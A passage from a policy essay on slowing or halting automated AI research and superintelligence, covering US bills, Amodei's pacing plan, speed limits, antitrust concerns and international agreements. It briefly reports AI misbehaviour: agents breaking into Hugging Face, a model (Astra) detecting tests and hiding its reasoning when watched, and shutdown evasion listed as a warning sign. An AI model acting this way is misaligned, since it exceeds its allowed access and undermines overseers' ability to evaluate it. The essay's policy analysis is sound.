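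Another measure would protect model weights. The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres would agree on security standards and build a data centre that could withstand attacks by foreign states. RAND, a research organisation, estimates the cost at $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. Companies could donate the hardware. The government could move a dangerous model to the data centre in an emergency, or test one there with less risk of it escaping.

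The export controls have no such cost. IFP wants the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to stop China from buying more of the machines that make advanced chips. The bureau already has the power to do this, and a bill called the MATCH Act would force the administration to act. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and that American models are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add seven more months. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years.

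Together, CAISI and the early-warning system would cost $164 million a year, or about 50 cents per American, which seems easily worth it. The measures to extend America's lead are less clearly low-regret. Export controls make companies lose sales in China, and they might make China less willing to cooperate, when some of the other recommendations depend on its cooperation. More power stations and data centres would also give automated research more computing power. IFP replies that a longer lead gives the United States time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

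IFP is also more cautious than Chan and colleagues about compulsory disclosure. It would let companies decide whether to publish data on how far they have automated their research, and would use the law mainly to require information about risks. But a company whose research was speeding up might have the most reason to withhold that data. Confidential reporting to the government would ease much of the worry about trade secrets, so the case for making it compulsory looks stronger.

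Chan and colleagues' other priorities, steering and adaptation, go further than most of IFP's list. Governments could develop ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, or require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks. They could support safety research and neglected medicines with prizes, tax incentives or promises to buy the results. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

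To prepare to adapt, governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI. They could use AI in their own work to respond faster, but require those systems to obey the law. Citizens could get early access to capable AI to help them expose official abuses. Medicine shows why this preparation has to start early. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

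### Congress after the midterms

Many of these measures require legislation from Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That leaves them short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan interest in several areas but called the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

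Members had not even settled which committee should handle the subject. In September Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate select committee on AI because the subject "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego had made a similar request two weeks earlier, and Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee. In October Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel, but some of his future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction (Lau and colleagues). Chuck Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen on 1 December to remain the Senate Democrats' leader, had not taken a position.

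A new committee could build up expertise, but according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, earlier working groups and committees produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

The main frontier-safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It began as part of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They split the draft into several bills because a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

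The Act would require companies training frontier models to plan for severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations. Developers would also have to explain how they weigh risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on that use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state laws already impose some of these duties, but the independent reviews would add the outside check that Kwon and Casper found missing in California and New York.

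Several other bills cover parts of the same ground:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. This comes closest to an alarm for an intelligence explosion.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who reveal serious dangers to the public, even if no law has been broken.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights. But its penalties would apply only once the company released a model, so it would miss the risks of purely internal use.
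- Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill in September that would make developers test their models with government experts. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, showed interest.

The most disputed part of the Obernolte–Trahan package would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models. Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually replace state ones, but only after Congress has decided what the federal rules will be. In 2025 they opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered nothing in place of the laws it blocked, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The new package would meet their condition if Congress enacted the override and the safety duties together. Now that its sponsors have split the package, Congress could pass one without the other.

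Members of Congress also disagree about how much to do. In September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", while Jeffries wanted immediate action, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

### Never used, or used too late

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that governments may never think they have enough. Officials can always ask for better data, and companies can argue that the latest warning is ambiguous, so the explosion may be over before everyone is convinced.

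Winter and Bullock don't list this objection, but their essay contains a reply to it. If AI progress levels off and the government never needs its new capacity, it will mostly have wasted money, which they consider a small loss. They want to start now because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, and a government that waits may act too late. They add that a well-informed government could respond less heavily in an emergency. People who want strict rules today can support these preparations while still campaigning for more.

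They give more space to the opposite fear, that a government with new powers will use them too soon or for bad ends. Their example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They favour oversight by elected politicians and deliberately propose no expansion of emergency powers.

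This restraint is sensible, but it weakens their reply about acting too late. Reports, auditors and experts can help a government recognise that an explosion has begun, but they can't slow it down. Without broader emergency powers, the government would probably need a new law to limit a company's research, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. In the worked case, AI research reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months, and some of that time would pass before anyone was sure what was happening.

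Congress could avoid the delay by passing limits in advance that take effect automatically when a trigger is met. Winter and Bullock mention such rules as one promising option. But legislators would then have to agree on the trigger and the response before the evidence arrived, the kind of early commitment the strategy was meant to postpone.

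## Slow automated AI research by agreement

Pacing would slow the development of new frontier models while people kept using existing AI systems. Companies might agree on limits among themselves, or a government might set limits for all of them. Many advocates of pacing are employees of the companies that would have to slow down.

### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that IFP answered with its 23 recommendations. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls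 For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down or describe the tools for doing so. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Business Standard reported that John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well wipe out humanity, found the letter too soft. He doubted that more security and oversight would achieve anything once AI was seriously improving itself.

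The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. An early count that thezvi quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some leading researchers fear than of what most employees think.

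The signatories' main argument for involving governments is that any company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, explains why it would lose more ground as AI research speeds up. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI were doing all its research at ten times today's pace, the same pause would put the company behind by ten months' worth of progress at today's pace, and the rival would be speeding up in the meantime.

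In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws said that coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks whether coordination is so hard, given that several people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

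His first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. A company can invite evaluators in without a new law, but only a law could force an unwilling company to accept them. Anthropic committed to doing so immediately, and OpenAI followed within a day.

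Evaluators have had less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have intellectual property to protect and that evaluators are not getting everything an employee would. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, so a law on embedded evaluators would also need to protect those conversations.

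The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some cooperation on standards already exists. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules.

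Limits on progress are legally harder to arrange because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise by rivals to delay better products might fall into either group. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found that this worry was already discouraging cooperation on safety, and Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance.

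Congress could create a safe harbour protecting specified kinds of cooperation from antitrust prosecution. Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggests. That would help companies share research, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for such agreements, but thinks regulating every American frontier developer would work better because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Regulation would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies don't have to make agreements with each other to obey the same law.

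The third step is coordination with rival states, above all China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Amodei describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI self-improvement at the third. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, although presidents can make less formal agreements without it. Each country would then need domestic rules to bind its own companies. Amodei compares the speed limit to the arms control agreements of the 1970s, but it would be harder to verify, because satellites could count the missiles those agreements capped, while nobody can measure self-improvement from outside a data centre.

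### What a speed limit would measure

One kind of speed limit would cap how much AI capabilities may improve in a given period. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that companies write such limits into their own safety policies. A company would work out how fast it could advance without outpacing its safety procedures, and commit to going no faster. It could measure its pace by tracking how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

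Davidson considers AI very dangerous once it can make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If training requirements halved every year in that period, they would then halve every four months, falling eightfold in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without using more computing power. He therefore proposes that a company pause at twice the 2020–23 pace, unless it already has strong safeguards. A company would reach that point if it made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. Because progress might accelerate suddenly, Davidson also counts it as a warning sign if AI passes tests showing it can do many research tasks by itself.

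Whether progress crosses Davidson's warning line depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier worked case, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which would cut training requirements 16-fold over 18 months. If requirements halved once a year in 2020–23, the warning line is an eightfold fall, and progress would be well past it. If they halved every eight months, the line is about 23-fold, and progress would still be below it. A regulator would have to settle the baseline before setting a limit. It would also have to allow for companies learning exactly how capable a model is only after training it.

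A government could instead cap the computing power that companies give to automated research. Computing power is easier to define than capability, but 80,000 Hours compares limiting it to rationing a car's fuel, since a more efficient engine goes further on the same tank. In the earlier formula, halving the computing power that runs AI researchers would cut the pace of software progress to about 38% of its previous rate. Software would still improve, and after about two and a half years it would be twelve times better and progress would be back at the old pace. To hold the pace steady, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about 18% each time software quality doubled. These figures assume that AI does all the research.

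The cap would also require someone to separate capabilities research from safety research. Davidson suggests that companies use at least twice as much computing power on AI workers solving alignment as on those improving capabilities. He is less sure about this than about any of his other measures, partly because the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart.

The last option is a required safety review between one generation of models and the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's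 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing companies more as research gets faster. It would hardly affect a company that built one new generation a year. But it would allow only about four to six generations a year in which each model helped build the next, however quickly the AI worked. In the worked case, software quality doubles in under 90 days from the third doubling onwards, so if each doubling were a new generation, the longer wait, of 90 days, would start to slow progress after about eight months. The main loophole is the phrase "much more capable", because a company could improve its model in many small steps and claim that none of them counted.

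Waiting is only useful if the review can find problems. 80,000 Hours likes safety checkpoints because they delay a company exactly as long as the problem lasts, but doubts that current tests are good enough. When outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

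A reviewer could at least check a company's working practices. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, offer four minimum safeguards, which came out of a workshop of 20 experts. The authors include researchers at Chinese universities and laboratories, which makes the list a plausible starting point for an international standard. Developers should:

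- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems, even when AI does most of the work;
- be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run;
- quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research;
- have enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing their critical software.

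The first two should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which losing the agents would reduce a company's productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. The other two have a later deadline, when AI could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues say these thresholds are deadlines rather than signals to start work. Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for a threshold before starting would be late.

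The waiting period looks like the best of the three kinds of limit to start with. A regulator can check a date more easily than a rate of progress, and doesn't have to recalculate it as software improves. Amodei would also give the government a stronger power, to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed values for those thresholds.

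### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without an agreement. Sam Altman said the July incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and held back its biggest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more tests. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra even though the outside testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours.

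Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Both measures were still in place in early December. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

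These cases weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay anyway. But several weeks is much shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. Other companies also kept going, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses show that a company can interrupt training and move people to safety work without collapsing, but they are weak evidence that it would keep doing so while a rival pulled ahead.

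### If a competitor doesn't match

Both companies' safety commitments now depend partly on what their competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not adequately control the risks, a change that thezvi criticises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

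A company that promises to slow its AI research may include a clause that releases it from the promise if a rival does not slow down. This is reasonable for one company, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But if every company has such a clause, a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. A company might also invoke the clause on a rumour about what a rival was doing.

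Davidson allows a similar exception to his speed limits, but only where keeping the promise would make a company fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Embedded evaluators could supply the evidence if the competitor had let them in, which is a good reason to agree on evaluators before limits. Amodei doesn't think voluntary promises are enough, since one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

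### The cartel charge

Critics see a business motive. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accusing the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to hold back supply, usually to keep prices high. Frontier developers that slowed down together could keep selling their current models while spending less on competing to replace them.

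Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks the government to impose them on competitors. Audits cost a large company little relative to its revenue, but they could be a serious burden for a start-up. Townhall adds that Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and would catch up unless regulation held them back.

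Supporters reply that the limits would apply only to the leaders. In a statement archived by The Code, Anthropic's side points out that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies, those below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the best models but not companies that are catching up. That would shrink Anthropic's lead, whereas a cartel would normally try to protect its members' position. Anthropic would still keep some advantage, because a challenger that caught up would face the same limit and could not pull ahead.

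The design therefore matters more than the motive, because a limit on the most capable models would mostly help challengers, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly help incumbents. Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay left out companies' liability for harm caused by their products. In November, Amodei wrote that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability claims, and that he wanted the law to cover only frontier developers.

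The critics have a stronger case about the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies, has donors with close ties to Anthropic. An evaluator with a contract as large as Accenture's has an obvious reason to please its client. A public agency could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

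That would give the agency more power, which worries Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei has written pages about making AI behave but nothing about the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei would require any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Whether that restrains the officials would depend on details he has not yet supplied, such as what evidence they would need and how quickly a company could appeal.

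## Halt or delay superintelligence by law and treaty

Pacing works only if somebody notices that AI research is going too fast and slows it down in time. Supporters of a halt doubt that anyone could do this once AI does most of the research. They want governments to set a limit now, well short of superintelligence (AI that is far better than the best humans in almost every field), and forbid anyone to exceed it.

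### Why draw the line early

They argue mainly that there may be no later chance to act. Once research is much faster than today, even noticing a problem could take too long. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. At ten times today's pace, AI would make almost five months' worth of progress in two weeks.

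A halt would also be harder to impose by then. Cutting off the supply of new chips would not stop research running on existing ones, so officials would have to find the software and shut it down, perhaps against the wishes of a company whose AI was far better than the government's.

Some of the measurement is also easier with a fixed line than with a speed limit, which needs a baseline, or a trigger, which needs agreement on what counts as evidence. For example, a regulator can check whether a training run used more than a certain number of operations, at least if the company keeps honest records.

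The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows where the danger begins. A government that draws the line early might block harmless and useful AI for years. If r is below 1, the explosion would not have happened even without a halt. Supporters accept this risk because they think a needless halt, which a government can lift, is a much smaller mistake than losing control of a superintelligent system, perhaps permanently. That reply holds only if governments can lift the halt in practice, so how it ends matters as much as where the line is.

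### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 on 23 September as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily freeze advanced AI.

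Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence while preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

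The ban extends to systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. These include evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That provision bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because a company could break the law by automating its research long before it had a superintelligent model.

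The House bill generally counts an AI system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s, which became the industry's standard AI chip in 2023, would take about a month to perform that many operations. During the freeze, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular use) an advanced system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released.

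The freeze would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Companies would then need the department's permission, first to develop an advanced model and again to deploy it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

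Company decision-makers and people acting outside a company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its assets and its right to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties might deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from superintelligence, even if a fine would not.

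Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The Senate bill is still in the Commerce Committee and the House bill is still in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban to top her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. But the Democrats will still be short of 60 Senate votes, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".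 The bill has almost no chance of becoming law while he is president unless he changes his mind.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence ends badly. In July 2026 it published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. The group calls its recommendation Plan A.

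In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's group doesn't think the world can avoid superintelligence forever, but believes that governments can slow its development until people are ready. Sanders and Casar disagree that it can't be avoided forever, since their ban has no end date.

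Plan A controls chips and also restricts dangerous progress in algorithms. This matters for a ten-year delay because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. However, the plan leaves the supply chain for AI chips in place.

Governments with enough political will for Plan A might be able to go further and dismantle that supply chain. This would crash the stock market and require expensive compensation for the affected companies, though most of the harm might stay within the AI industry. It would also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 modern chips could do 10^25 operations in about three days. Such a project would give its owner little military or political advantage while governments still had large, supervised stocks of chips, but it might give a decisive advantage in a world that had destroyed its chip industry.

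The delay ends with a handoff, in which people entrust most of the remaining problems to AI systems that have become safe and competent enough to solve them. Some of these problems are philosophical, such as what a good future would look like. One of the plan's authors thinks AI might be able to solve nearly all of them, but concedes that AI this competent may be very difficult to build and might not arise by default.

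This is a serious gap because the ten years are meant to prepare for the handoff. Researchers can test whether an AI system writes working code, but they have no agreed test of its philosophical judgement. If the systems were not ready by 2040, the two governments would have to extend the delay, and each would have had ten years to build up an industry that opposed an extension.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recommends Kokotajlo partly for the accuracy of his forecasts about AI from 2021 to 2025. That record gives some reason to take his 2030 date seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China would cooperate for a decade, which the scenario presents as plausible enough to aim for.

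### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has the most detailed international rules of the three designs. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development while people kept using safe existing AI.

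Its limits are much lower than those in the U.S. House bill. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. The limit on training runs is between the amounts used for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25. The agreement would also ban a repeat of DeepSeek's cheap base model, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would be under the House bill's limit.

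Countries would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a registered facility where inspectors could monitor it. A cluster at that limit, running at a typical 40% of its top speed, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring of training runs begins, and about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24. The limit would therefore make a secret banned run very slow, unless someone combined many small clusters or found a much more efficient method.

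To protect that margin, the agreement also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. A method for training one model across thousands of small, scattered computers might do both. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft because inspectors have to find out what scientists are working on. This is harder than counting chips, since a good idea may need only a few people and little equipment.

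The United States and China would not have to trust each other, because inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check how registered facilities used them. Countries could demand inspections of suspicious sites, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would supply further evidence. If a country broke the rules or refused to join while building dangerous AI, coalition members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against its facilities.

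The threat of force makes the agreement more credible but also more dangerous, because a government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden one, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a war. MIRI's team accepts that there is no political will for such an agreement. It thinks the draft would have been technically sufficient if adopted in 2025, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. AI has since advanced a great deal, and several existing models may already be useful for the research the draft would forbid.

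### The designs compared

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Superintelligence and its warning signs; during the freeze, training, modifying or newly deploying systems at or above 10^25 operations | The pace towards superintelligence, including dangerous progress in algorithms | Training above 10^24 operations, post-training above 10^23, unregistered chip clusters and dangerous research |
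| Who enforces | A new US department | The American and Chinese governments | A coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors |
| What remains allowed | Models already released, unless they show banned traits; development below the threshold | Slower AI development and chip production | Existing safe AI; smaller training runs, monitored above 10^22 operations |
| What ends the halt | For the freeze, a working department with safety rules; for the ban, a new act of Congress | AI fit for a handoff, reached in 2040 in the scenario | A judgement that development can continue without catastrophic risk |

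The American bill could take effect soonest because it needs only one country's consent, but it would bind only that country. MIRI's draft would be the hardest to evade, but also the hardest to agree on. Plan A explains most clearly what people should do with the extra time.

### Models already over the line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, so the House bill's threshold is well below the frontier. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

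The sponsors can reply that the freeze would not take away models people already use, and that a low threshold is a precaution in case better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous. But the ban on modification could cause trouble for ordinary users. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and anyone can download it. Read literally, the freeze would stop a hospital from fine-tuning that model to summarise patient records. It could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. Exceptions for safety repairs and for small changes to old models would solve most of this problem without letting anyone build a stronger model.

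The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which could keep it up to date. But the freeze would apply before there was a secretary.

The libertarian magazine Reason has a different complaint. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. There is a good deal of truth in this, since Sanders and Casar announced their bill with a warning that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research, and the list of banned traits includes much of the same. A company could therefore own an illegal system on the day the law took effect.

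Tom's Guide points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and the department could supervise the removal of a dangerous capability instead of destroying the whole model. How many products survived would depend on how capable a model had to be to count as dangerous. The bill should define that threshold clearly, because it carries prison sentences of up to 20 years.

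### If other countries carry on

If a country stops alone, its rivals may take over the work. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, raised this objection at a conference in September, rejecting the idea that America could limit itself and expect China to follow.

According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Casar answered at the same conference that a pause in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. He also argued that American rules would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty", and the bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

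Casar is partly right about the copying, because if the United States stopped, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from. But they also do their own research. If China kept its present pace, it would catch up in about eight months, based on IFP's estimate of the American lead. Without newer American models to learn from, it might take a year or more.

The freeze could easily last that long. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency than the proposed department, in July 2010. It opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until 2013. A three-year freeze would probably outlast the American lead, so the freeze makes most sense as an opening offer that ends if China has not joined by a set date.

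Plan A and MIRI's draft avoid most of this problem by including China from the start, but it is harder to get both governments to agree before either has stopped. American companies might also move their research to a third country, which is why MIRI's draft allows action against countries that stay outside the coalition.

### How a halt would end

Temporary halts can last much longer than expected. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s and to reconsider the suspension by 1990. The suspension is still in force, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Conservationists see this as a success, but it shows that promising a review does not guarantee that a halt will end.

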